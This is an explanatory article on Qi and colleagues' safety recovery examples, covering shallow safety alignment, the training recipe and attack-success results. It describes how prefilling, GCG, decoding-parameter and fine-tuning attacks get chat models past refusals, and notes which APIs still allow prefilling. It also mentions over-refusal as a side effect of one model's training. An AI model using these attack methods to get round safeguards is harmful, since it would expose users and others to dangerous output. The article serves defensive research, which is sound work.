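# Safety recovery examples: training a language model to return to refusal after a harmful opening (Qi et al., 2024)

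## Why a model that refuses can still continue a harmful answer

Safety recovery examples are training data meant to teach a chat model to return to refusal after it has begun a harmful answer. Each example joins a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind proposed them in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025, first circulated in June 2024) as a remedy for a weakness in the chat models of the time. They tried the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's chat model with about seven billion parameters.

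A model may refuse almost every harmful request and still continue a harmful answer when someone else has written the first few words.

### Tokens, base models and safety training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the request and the response so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the response and runs the model again. This loop doesn't record where earlier tokens came from, so if a person types the first five tokens of the response, the model computes the sixth just as it would if it had produced those five itself.

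Developers build a chat model in two stages. Training on a large body of text gives a base model, which continues text fluently but has little tendency to refuse. The second stage turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate responses that people wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it generates its own responses, and training makes the ones with higher reward scores more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Llama-2-7B is a base model, and Llama-2-7B-Chat as Meta released it (the initial model) is its safety-trained version.

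Qi and colleagues claim that safety training changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a response, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They call this shallow safety alignment. A precursor to this idea is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis of 2023, which holds that alignment training mostly changes the format a model uses when interacting with users. Qi and colleagues propose shallow alignment as a shared reason why several known attacks work, but they say it does not explain every attack.

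### A product with one small factor

Write x for a harmful request and h for a harmful answer, with h₁ as the answer's first token and h₂… as everything after it. Since tokens come one at a time, the probability π that the model gives to the whole answer is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂… | x, h₁)

The first factor is the chance of starting the harmful answer, and the second is the chance of going on with it after that start. Some invented numbers make the consequence plain. (Any exact wording hundreds of tokens long has a minute probability, so the second factor here stands for the chance that the rest is harmful in some wording or other.)

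| Invented model | Harmful opening | Harmful rest, after that opening | Harmful answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shallow safety training | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Deeper safety training | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

Suppose a tester sends 330 harmful requests to each of the two safety-trained models. On average, the shallow model gives about 0.25 harmful answers and the deeper one gives practically none, so both pass. If the tester instead supplies the harmful first token, the model's probability of choosing that token no longer affects the result. The shallow model then produces a harmful answer 80% of the time, compared with 2% for the deeper one.

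Qi and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The model then never produces the answer on its own, but it is certain to complete it if someone supplies the first token. The same reasoning applies to a longer harmful prefix, meaning the first k tokens of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues consider safety training deep if the rest of the answer stays unlikely after such a prefix, even for a fairly large k.

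### The evidence from 2024

Most of the measurements use HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rates the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Only answers rated 5 count as harmful, so the percentages are best read as the share of answers that are clearly harmful. Qi and colleagues call this share the harmfulness rate when there is no attack and the attack success rate (ASR) when there is one.

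Each model began nearly all its refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

To measure how refusal phrases affect harmfulness, Qi et al. (2024) took base models, which had received no safety training, began their responses with a refusal phrase, and let the models write the rest. The harmfulness rates were as follows.

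| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers 0% of the time for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma. Starting a base model's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" therefore made it roughly as safe, by this measure, as its safety-trained version. In ordinary text, people who write those words rarely go on to do what they have just declined to do, and a base model learns this pattern before any safety training. Shorter phrases prevent fewer harmful answers. After "I cannot" alone, the Llama base model still gave a harmful answer about one time in six.

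This experiment shows that a developer could get most of the visible safety by changing only the opening of a model's responses. To find out whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions of each model token by token.

Qi et al. used KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q over the next token, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all tokens, and it is zero when the two are identical. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens, one refusing and one complying, the safety-trained model might give them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 where the base model gives 0.30 and 0.70. The divergence is then about 1.14. If the safety-trained model gives 0.32 and 0.68 instead, the divergence is about 0.001.

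Qi et al. used a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with its safety training removed to generate a harmful answer to each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests. They fed each answer to both the base model and the safety-trained model, and computed the divergence between the two models' predictions at every position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Deep inside a harmful answer, the safety-trained model's predictions were close to those of the base model, which had no safety training.

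A large KL divergence shows that two models' predictions differ, but not whether the shift is towards safety or harm. Interpreting it as a safety gap therefore also relies on a behavioural test, in which the safety-trained models' chance of producing harmful content rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied prefix grew longer.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar profile in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. The late value is well above zero, so "shallow" means that safety training affects later tokens much less than early ones, but still affects them.

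### How attacks use the gap, and who can prefill today

A prefilling attack begins the model's response with a harmful prefix and lets the model continue from there. The GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) attack adds a string to the request that is automatically optimised to make a compliant opening more likely, so that the model itself writes the tokens an attacker would supply in a prefilling attack. A decoding-parameter attack samples many answers under varied generation settings and keeps the most harmful. This works because eventually one of the answers will not open with the usual refusal.

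Fine-tuning attacks instead change the model's parameters by training it further on harmful data until it stops refusing. The opening of the response matters most here too. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens, within a handful of training steps.

Prefilling requires control over the response as well as the request. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has that control and can also switch off any filter around the model. Open-weight models were still vulnerable to prefilling in February 2026, when Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models from six providers and obtained harmful responses from all of them.

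Commercial interfaces differ on prefilling, as of December 2026. Anthropic once recommended it to customers. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page from the period of its Claude 3 models, presents prefilling as a way to enforce a format or keep a character consistent in role-play. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), which the software company Agno published for its users in April. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that prefilling returns an error on the company's newest models. It also tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, the sampling settings that a decoding-parameter attack varies.

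Other providers still let users prefill a response, for ordinary reasons such as fixing the language or format of a reply. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a beta setting that forces an answer to begin with text from the user, and it also accepts supplied reasoning text. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* documents an equivalent option. Huawei Cloud, in instructions dated August 2026, offers it for DeepSeek models that it hosts. An attacker can therefore prefill responses from these models without running them on their own hardware.

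It is still harder to say how shallow the safety training of the newest closed models is. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), a paper on defending models in multi-turn conversations, treats shallowness as a known property of current language models, but it cites the 2024 work for this. Outsiders also can't run the simplest test through an interface that rejects prefilled text.

### Why ordinary training leaves the gap

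Qi and colleagues attribute this behavior to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate human-written responses. People who write refusals refuse at once, and nobody starts explaining something dangerous and then breaks off to refuse, so the training set has no example of what to do after a harmful opening.

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach the model to recover from a harmful opening, because the model learns from responses it generates itself. But it rarely generates such openings. With the invented probability of 0.001, only about ten of 10,000 sampled responses would start harmfully, and the number would shrink as training continued, leaving almost nothing for the reward to penalise. This explanation is plausible but largely untested. Meta's training pipeline for Llama-2-7B-Chat is not public, so Qi et al. could not rerun it with different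 data to see whether the gap closed.

Two later papers look for a cause in the gradients used during training. The gradient for a token gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most affect that token's probability, and the gradient's size determines how strongly the token contributes to an update.

Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients than late ones, partly because an early token depends on a shorter chain of preceding text. They add that an early token influences every prediction that follows, so the parameters behind it collect contributions from many terms of the training loss. Late positions get a weaker signal, so the model's predictions there stay closer to the base model's. The researchers don't prove this mechanism, and their argument seems too broad because it applies to all next-token training, including the pre-training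 that teaches base models to handle long texts.

Their experiment is more persuasive about where the weakness is. At every step of generation, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. This reduced the success rate of a prefilling attack with four supplied tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. Preferences left over from the base model evidently contribute to the attack's success, whatever the reason they remain.

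*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO stays close to the base model at late positions in a response. The proof assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives each next token in the training data a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε. When a probability is that close to one, small changes in the model's internal scores barely change it. If those scores also change at no more than a rate C as the parameters change, the gradient of the late probabilities is smaller than C × √(2ε), so late tokens add little to each update. This effect persists from one step to the next provided that the training steps are small and certain derivatives stay bounded.

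The proof covers DPO, which can use complete harmful answers as the rejected half of a pair. In that case, a lack of harmful text in the training data cannot explain why the alignment is shallow, but the proof offers a reason why training might still act mainly on the opening. It does not cover reinforcement learning on sampled responses.

The near-certainty assumption is the weak point. With ε at 0.01, the bound is about 0.14 × C. But when Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the values rose sharply after the first few tokens and levelled off around 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which is no reduction. They call the measurements a "soft" counterpart of the assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well. That is fair, but the theorem describes an idealised model. For real models, it suggests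 a tendency whose size nobody has derived.

The proof suggests that training on refusal tokens placed after a harmful prefix might give a stronger signal. The model assigns these tokens probabilities far from one, so their gradients need not be small.

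## How the recovery examples are built and trained on

Qi and colleagues made a small dataset to fill this gap in the training data. In each example, a refusal follows the opening of a harmful answer. They built the examples from 256 triplets (x, h, r), each containing a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r.

### From triplet to training example

Most of the requests come from red-teaming data that Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022, in which people deliberately tried to get harmful output from a language model. Qi and colleagues made sure that none of the requests appeared in the benchmarks they planned to test on. The initial model generated the refusals. It would not generate the harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy until it stopped refusing and used that copy to produce them. They keep their data out of the public code repository because it contains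 unsafe content, and anyone who wants it has to sign an agreement.

The training software draws a number k, keeps only the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and puts the refusal directly after them. For a request about bomb-making, the result looks like this:

| Part | Text | Trained to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request, x | A request for step-by-step instructions | No |
| Harmful prefix, h₁…h_k | "Step 1: Gather [harmful word]" | No |
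| Refusal, r | "I cannot fulfill your request. It's not…" | Yes |

The refusal interrupts the harmful text mid-sentence because the initial model generated it from the request alone, without the harmful prefix. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting text is incoherent. They see this as the reason to construct it artificially, since ordinary training would almost never supply it. The abrupt join also trains the model to return to refusal mid-sentence, which is where a prefilled prefix often stops.

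The harmful text in training came from an altered Llama model, while the prefixes in the main prefilling test came from an altered GPT-3.5-Turbo. The trained model therefore can't do well on this test merely by recognising how the Llama model writes harmful answers.

### The loss, term by term

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this quantity:

α × E[−log π(r | x, h₁…h_k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

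E is an average over examples, and −log π grows as the model assigns a response lower probability. The first term covers the triplets, with a new k each time. The second covers ordinary requests x′ with answers y′, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

In the first term, the harmful prefix is to the right of the conditioning bar, so the model processes it as context and training raises only the probability of the refusal that follows. If the loss also included −log π(h₁…h_k | x), each step would make the harmful opening more likely, and the procedure would partly work as a fine-tuning attack. When k is zero, there is no prefix and the example is a plain refusal like those in ordinary safety training.

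The model mostly has to learn to switch from the harmful prefix to a refusal. The refusals are its own output, so it should already assign high probability to their later words once the first few are in place. The difficult token is the first one after the prefix. If the refusal starts with "I" and the initial model gives that token a probability of 0.01, it adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.95 cuts that to about 0.05.

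The loss lowers the probability of the harmful continuation only indirectly, by raising the probability of the refusal. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so when "I" has probability 0.95, all other tokens together have 0.05. Training therefore reduces the second factor in the product from the previous section, the probability of continuing a harmful answer after it has started.

Because k varies, the model also has more than one chance to turn back, whereas a model trained to turn back at one fixed depth would have only one. If training with varied k gave the model only a 10% chance of breaking off at each token, and those chances were independent, the probability that it would still be writing the harmful answer after 20 tokens would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

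### The utility anchor

A model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything. The second term of the loss guards against this with a utility anchor, a set of ordinary requests paired with the initial model's own answers. The requests come from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions. Qi and colleagues generated new answers with the initial model instead of using Alpaca's, which would have pulled the model towards someone else's style and content.

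This choice has a neat mathematical consequence. Write π₀ for the initial model. If the answers are random samples from π₀, the average loss on an ordinary request is

E[−log π(y′ | x′)] = H(π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where H(π₀) is the entropy of the initial model's answers, a measure of how varied they are. Training can't change H(π₀), so the only way to reduce this term is to reduce the KL divergence between the initial model and the new one. The anchor thus acts as a penalty for drifting away from the initial model on ordinary requests. The identity is only approximate here, because the paper's default sampling settings (a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6) favour the likelier tokens and drop the unlikely ones.

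The anchor trains the model on every token of an ordinary answer. The training data therefore includes many answers the model should finish, alongside harmful ones it should break off, and the model has to learn to distinguish them by their content.

### Settings and scale

Qi and colleagues use C for the maximum length of a harmful prefix in training and p for the probability that a safety example has a prefix. They trained their main model, the augmented model, with these values.

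| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| p | 0.5 (otherwise k = 0) |
| C | 100, with k uniform from 1 to 100 |
| α | 0.2 |
| Examples per batch | 16 safety, 64 ordinary |
| Passes through the 256 triplets | 10 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Qi et al. implement α through the makeup of each batch, in which 16 of the 80 examples are safety examples, a share of 0.2. The published training command splits each batch across four processors, with four safety examples and 16 ordinary ones on each. It updates all of the model's parameters.

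The training run is short. Each step uses 16 triplets, so one pass takes 16 steps and ten passes take about 160. Over the run, the model processes about 2,560 safety examples. About 1,280 of them have a harmful prefix, which is a tenth of all the examples it trains on. These prefixes average about 50 tokens.

Each triplet appears with a prefix about five times, usually cut at a different place. Each prefix length from 1 to 100 tokens occurs about 13 times during training, and only about 64 examples have a prefix of five tokens or fewer. There are 25,600 possible combinations of triplet and prefix length, so the model trains on at most 5% of them. If it reliably returns to refusal on new requests after a prefix of any length, it must have generalised a good deal from these examples.

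### What changed, and what the set-up leaves open

Qi and colleagues repeated their token-by-token comparison with the augmented model in place of the initial one. At the later tokens of harmful answers, the augmented model's KL divergence from the base model was much higher than the initial model's. Training on the recovery examples had therefore changed the predictions at those tokens, which the original safety training had left almost unchanged.

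They caution that this rise does not by itself show a shift towards safety. Suppose that, after some harmful prefix, the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01 and the augmented model gives it 0.95. If we group all other tokens together, the divergence is about 4.2. It would be just as large if the favoured token were an irrelevant word, or one that led to a more harmful answer. The researchers presented the rise as a sign of deeper alignment in their June 2024 preprint, and added this warning for the conference version.

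Qi et al. say their main limitation is that they had to patch a finished model, because Meta's training pipeline is not public. They call their implementation "inherently sub-optimal" and say they would like to run the whole process from the start if they get access to comparable data. Their experiment shows that a brief repair can change an existing model, but not how recovery examples would fare inside a full training pipeline, where later stages might reinforce or weaken the new behaviour.

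The main comparison also lacks a control, such as a copy of the initial model trained for the same 160 steps on plain refusals. It compares the augmented model with the initial model, so some of the improvement could in principle come from the additional refusal training alone. However, the researchers' tests with different values of C provide evidence about the role of the prefixes.

### Other ways to the same end

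Other groups developed similar methods. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), which appeared a month after Qi et al.'s preprint, also places harmful openings of random length before a safe response. Each such example contains only one switch from harm to refusal, so the paper adds a second objective that trains the switch at every position in the harmful answer. A 100-token answer then gives about 100 training positions instead of one.

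*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) likewise trains the model to refuse after a partial unsafe answer. It adds unlearning, which targets harmful knowledge directly, whereas recovery examples make harmful text less likely only by making refusal more likely. It also gives extra weight to the most important refusal tokens, which fits the calculation above, where nearly all the difficulty is in the first word of the switch to refusal.

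Circuit breakers change a model's internal representations of harmful text, which are long lists of numbers computed at each layer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models with a loss that measures the cosine similarity between the original model's representation of a harmful passage and the new model's. The similarity is one when the two point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular, and training pushes it down to zero. A second loss keeps the representations of ordinary text close to the originals, much as the utility anchor does for ordinary answers. Its data include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to guard against over-refusal.

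On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 84.9% to 3.3%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. These figures come from a different model and benchmark, so they can't be compared with the Llama-2 results. Qi and colleagues see both methods as sharing the basic idea of stopping a harmful answer after it has begun. Users may see different output, though, because recovery training aims for a readable refusal, while circuit breakers can make the model produce incoherent text when they activate.

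Recovery examples may not be necessary for depth. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses and changed only how training proceeds through them. They scored each pair by whether the model's answer before DPO was closer to the safe response or the unsafe one, then trained in three stages from easy pairs to hard ones. DPO normally measures progress against a fixed reference model, but they replaced the reference after each stage with the model trained so far.

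They also measured whether safety training made the tokens of unsafe responses more or less likely. For each token, they subtracted the log of its probability after training from the log of its probability before, so a positive number means the token became less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, the average over three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum.

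Even so, prefilling attacks succeeded between 15.3% and 29.1% of the time against the curriculum-trained models, compared with 34.2% to 60.0% after standard DPO. Evidently, a model trained to make one harmful text very unlikely can still write others. A recovery example gives the model a specific text to write instead, which may be its practical advantage, but none of these studies compared the two methods on the same model.

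In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) began safety training much earlier, during pretraining. They split the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier add a verdict of safe or unsafe after each one. Each unsafe verdict is followed by a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to judge what it has just written and stop if it is unsafe. Later training on conversations keeps the same format.

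This approach avoids patching a finished model, but it requires pretraining a new one, and the main experiments used models with only 1.7 billion parameters. Models trained on the verdicts from pretraining onward caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for models trained on them only later, though they raised slightly more false alarms. Under prefilling attacks, the model trained this way gave fewer harmful answers than a conventionally trained one or SafeLM, a model pretrained on filtered and rewritten data. However, the verdicts come at intervals, so the model can continue a harmful passage for some length before reaching the next one, whereas a recovery example can teach it to stop at any token.

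## Which attacks the training resists, and how far into a response

Qi and colleagues found that after about 160 training steps, Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted prefilling almost completely, but an attacker who optimised a string against the model still got a harmful answer to nearly one request in five on average.

| Attack | Requests | Initial model | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
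| Prefilling, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Decoding-parameter | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding-parameter | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are the sets of harmful requests on which the inventors of GCG and of the decoding-parameter attack first tested them.

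The training imitates prefilling attacks, which succeeded against the augmented model less than 5% of the time at every prefill length in the table. With 40 tokens prefilled, the initial model gave clearly harmful answers to about 188 of the 330 requests, and the augmented model to about 15.

For GCG, the researchers optimised a new string against each model, using 50 harmful requests and 500 steps. This is a harder test of the augmented model than reusing strings found for the initial model. Because the optimisation sometimes fails, they ran it ten times per model and averaged the three most successful runs. This gives a higher figure than averaging all ten runs, but it is a sensible estimate of the risk because a real attacker can also try repeatedly and keep the best string.

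The training only halved GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI. One possible reason is that GCG searches for a string that works on the model under attack, while a prefilled prefix is ordinary harmful text. The string is optimized only to produce a compliant opening, but it stays in the context for the whole response and may also make the model less likely to return to refusal.

The decoding-parameter attack tries 20 temperatures, nine values of top-k and 20 values of top-p. If each setting is varied separately, the model gives 49 answers per request. The attack succeeds if any of them is harmful, so even a small chance per answer can produce a high success rate. If every answer had an independent 1.6% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 49 would be harmful about 55% of the time (1 − 0.984⁴⁹), which is the attack's success rate against the initial model on HEx-PHI. A 0.24% chance per answer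 would give about 11%, the rate against the augmented model. Real requests differ in difficulty, so these per-answer chances are only rough equivalents.

The measured improvement also depends a good deal on which requests are used for testing. Attacks on the initial model succeeded more often with MaliciousInstruct requests than with those from the other benchmark, but on the augmented model they succeeded far less often.

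The table can't be used to rank the attacks because they were tested under different conditions. The GCG tests included Meta's official system prompt, a standing instruction that emphasises safety. The other two attacks were tested without it, and Qi and colleagues note that leaving it out generally makes prefilling more successful.

Qi et al. also tested three other attacks. Code Attack, which presents harmful requests as code, succeeded 82.5% of the time on the initial model and 53.5% on the augmented one. The success rate of a collection of jailbreak prompts shared by internet users fell from 4.0% to 0%, and Self-Cipher, which frames the conversation as a cipher, failed on both models. The Code Attack result is the most informative because the initial model already resisted the other two attacks. Recovery training teaches a model to break off text it recognises as harmful, but when a request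 is disguised as code, the harmful text may never appear in a form the model recognises.

Qi and colleagues say that their method is not meant to stop every jailbreak and may fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. For instance, an attacker could optimise for a harmful opening and also against the return to refusal. Their GCG test adapts the attack to the augmented model's parameters but still optimises only for the harmful opening, so it only partly tests the method against adaptive attacks.

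### Protection follows the length of the training prefixes

The researchers retrained the model with different values of C, the maximum length of a harmful prefix in training, and p, the probability that a safety example has a prefix. They then ran prefilling attacks with up to 160 supplied tokens. The main augmented model was trained with C = 100 and p = 0.5.

| Training | 5 tokens | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
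|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| C = 5, p = 0.5 | 3.0% | 8.8% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| C = 25, p = 0.5 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| C = 50, p = 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| C = 100, p = 0.5 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| C = 100, p = 0.25 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 14.8% |
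| C = 100, p = 0.75 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| C = 100, p = 1.0 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

A model trained on harmful prefixes of at most five tokens resisted five-token attacks well, but it was not much safer than the initial model when an attack supplied 40 tokens. With longer training prefixes, the model became vulnerable only further into the response.

The protection fades gradually past the longest training prefix. With C = 25, the attack succeeded 6.4% of the time at 20 tokens, 15.2% at 40 and 22.7% at 160, which is still less than half the initial model's rate. With C = 50, the rate barely changed between 80 and 160 tokens. The training evidently generalizes beyond the prefix lengths it used, but not to every depth.

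Raising p trains the model on more prefixes while keeping the total at about 2,560 safety examples. This helps mostly at long prefixes. With 160 tokens, the attack success rate fell from 14.8% at p = 0.25 to 5.2% at p = 1.0. Qi and colleagues describe the trend as monotonic, which is nearly right, but p = 0.25 did slightly better than p = 0.5 at five and ten tokens, by one to three requests out of 330.

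At p = 1.0, every safety example has a harmful prefix, so the model is never trained to refuse from the first token. It still gave no harmful answers when the attacker supplied no prefix. Brief training on recovery alone did not undo the refusals that Meta had trained into the model.

### Separating the prefixes from the extra refusals

The top row, which Qi and colleagues label "No Augmentation", shows the unmodified initial model. A reader could mistake it for the control that the study lacks.

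The rows with different C partly separate the effect of the prefixes from the effect of the extra refusal training. Each of those models trained on the same number of safety examples, about half of them plain refusals, yet at 40 tokens the attack success rate was 41.8% with C = 5 and 4.5% with C = 100. The length of the prefixes must account for that difference. The comparison lacks a model with p = 0, which would train on plain refusals alone.

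In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Qi's 256 triplets, one with plain refusals and the other with refusals placed after a harmful prefix. They then ran prefilling attacks on both models.

| Further training | 25 tokens | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful prefix | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |

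More practice at plain refusal left the model wide open to prefilling, so the prefixes deserve nearly all the credit.

The absolute figures are not comparable with Qi's, because Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Under that rule a harmless but rambling continuation counts as a success, whereas Qi's GPT-4 judge counted only the most harmful answers. This difference probably explains much of why attacks succeeded 75% to 84% of the time after plain refusal training here, but 42% to 57% of the time against the untouched model in Qi's tests. It does not explain the gap of 63 to 72 points between the two trained models, because both were scored by the same rule.

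The training also differed. Every harmful prefix was 50 tokens long, no safety example was a plain refusal, and each batch had equal numbers of safety and ordinary examples, rather than the one-to-four ratio in Qi et al. The model did best with 25 supplied tokens, a length not used in training. Training on a single prefix length therefore seems to protect against shorter harmful openings as well, but the attack success rate more than doubled between 50 and 100 tokens.

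Prefix training gave less protection when harmful text appeared later in the response than when it appeared at the start. These later attacks succeeded 18.4% to 34.3% of the time against the prefix-trained model, and 76.6% to 85.8% of the time against the model trained on plain refusals. Lyu and colleagues then trained a third model to recover from harmful text at varied positions, choosing for each example the position where the model was most likely to continue it. The same attacks succeeded 2.7% to 5.9% of the time against this model, which resisted ordinary prefilling about as well as the prefix-trained model.

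Qi et al. use "depth" to mean the number of harmful tokens after which a model can still return to refusal. A developer would want more than this kind of depth, because a model can learn to recover from a harmful opening and still be weaker against harmful text in the middle of a response. The remedy is to train the same way on a wider range of examples.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment on two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, but without the plain-refusal control. After prefix training, prefilling attacks on Llama succeeded 1.3% of the time with 25 supplied tokens and 29.0% with 100. On Gemma, the rates were 7.1% and 22.6%. Training at varied positions again helped the models resist harmful text that appeared later in a response. On Gemma, however, ordinary prefilling succeeded more often after this training than after prefix training at every length tested,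 reaching 29.2% at 100 tokens.

### After 500 tokens

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, used far longer prefixes. They fine-tuned a GPT model until it answered harmful requests in more than 3,500 tokens on average, then used the beginnings of those answers as prefixes. The models they tested included a Gemma-2-9B chat model with recovery training.

After a 500-token prefix, that model refused 47.0% of the HEx-PHI requests and between 56.0% and 61.3% on three other benchmarks. Google's released version of the same model refused between 0% and 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues present the first model's results as a failure of deep alignment, since about half the attacks still succeeded. But 500 tokens is five times the longest prefix in Qi's main recipe, and a model that had only memorised where to stop would have refused almost none of the requests.

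The researchers scored responses by looking for a refusal phrase in the 50 tokens after the prefix. They therefore counted a model as failing if it broke off later or moved on to harmless text without refusing. The true share of harmful continuations could be lower than the share counted as failures.

The recovery-trained models were probably Qi's own. Xiangyu Qi's account on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, hosts a Gemma-2-9B model labelled "With-Deeper-Safety-Alignment", last updated in July 2024, alongside the augmented Llama-2 model. If the tests used Qi's models, one strength is that the method's inventors trained them and a separate group attacked them, though that group was also promoting a rival defence.

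Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks that change only the request, on 50 AdvBench requests. GCG adds an optimised string to the request, while AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP rewrite it in fluent language.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, as released | 72% | 58% | 18% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, recovery-trained | 34% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, as released | 56% | 92% | 70% | 88% |
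| Gemma-2-9B, recovery-trained | 18% | 94% | 60% | 78% |

The GCG results agree with Qi's: recovery training greatly reduced the attack's success but left a real risk. Against AutoDAN, which rewrites requests, the training nearly eliminated successful attacks on Llama-2 but did nothing on Gemma-2, where the success rates of 92% and 94% differ by a single request. On another benchmark, JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests, AutoDAN succeeded 76% of the time against both versions of Gemma-2.

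A fluent rewrite may lead a model to treat the whole exchange as legitimate and continue without returning to refusal. That would explain the Gemma-2 results, but not the large gains on Llama-2. Zhang and colleagues report that the Llama-2 gains came with more over-refusal, so some of the gains may have come from the model becoming more cautious in general.

Small differences in method can greatly change measured attack success rates. Lyu and colleagues measured AutoDAN's success rate on the released Llama-2-7B-Chat at 0.5%, using 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, while Zhang and colleagues measured 58%. It is therefore much safer to compare rates within one study than across studies.

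A chat model's software marks the start of each of the model's turns with a few special tokens. For their own defence, Zhang and colleagues had the software insert these tokens in the middle of a response and checked whether the model then began to refuse. After the same 500-token prefixes, the released Gemma-2 model, with no further training, refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at those tokens flagged at least 99.7% of the harmful responses. The released model evidently still detected that the text was harmful, and lacked only the tendency to refuse while continuing a sentence. This may be why 256 triplets were enough to change its behaviour so much.

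### Newer models

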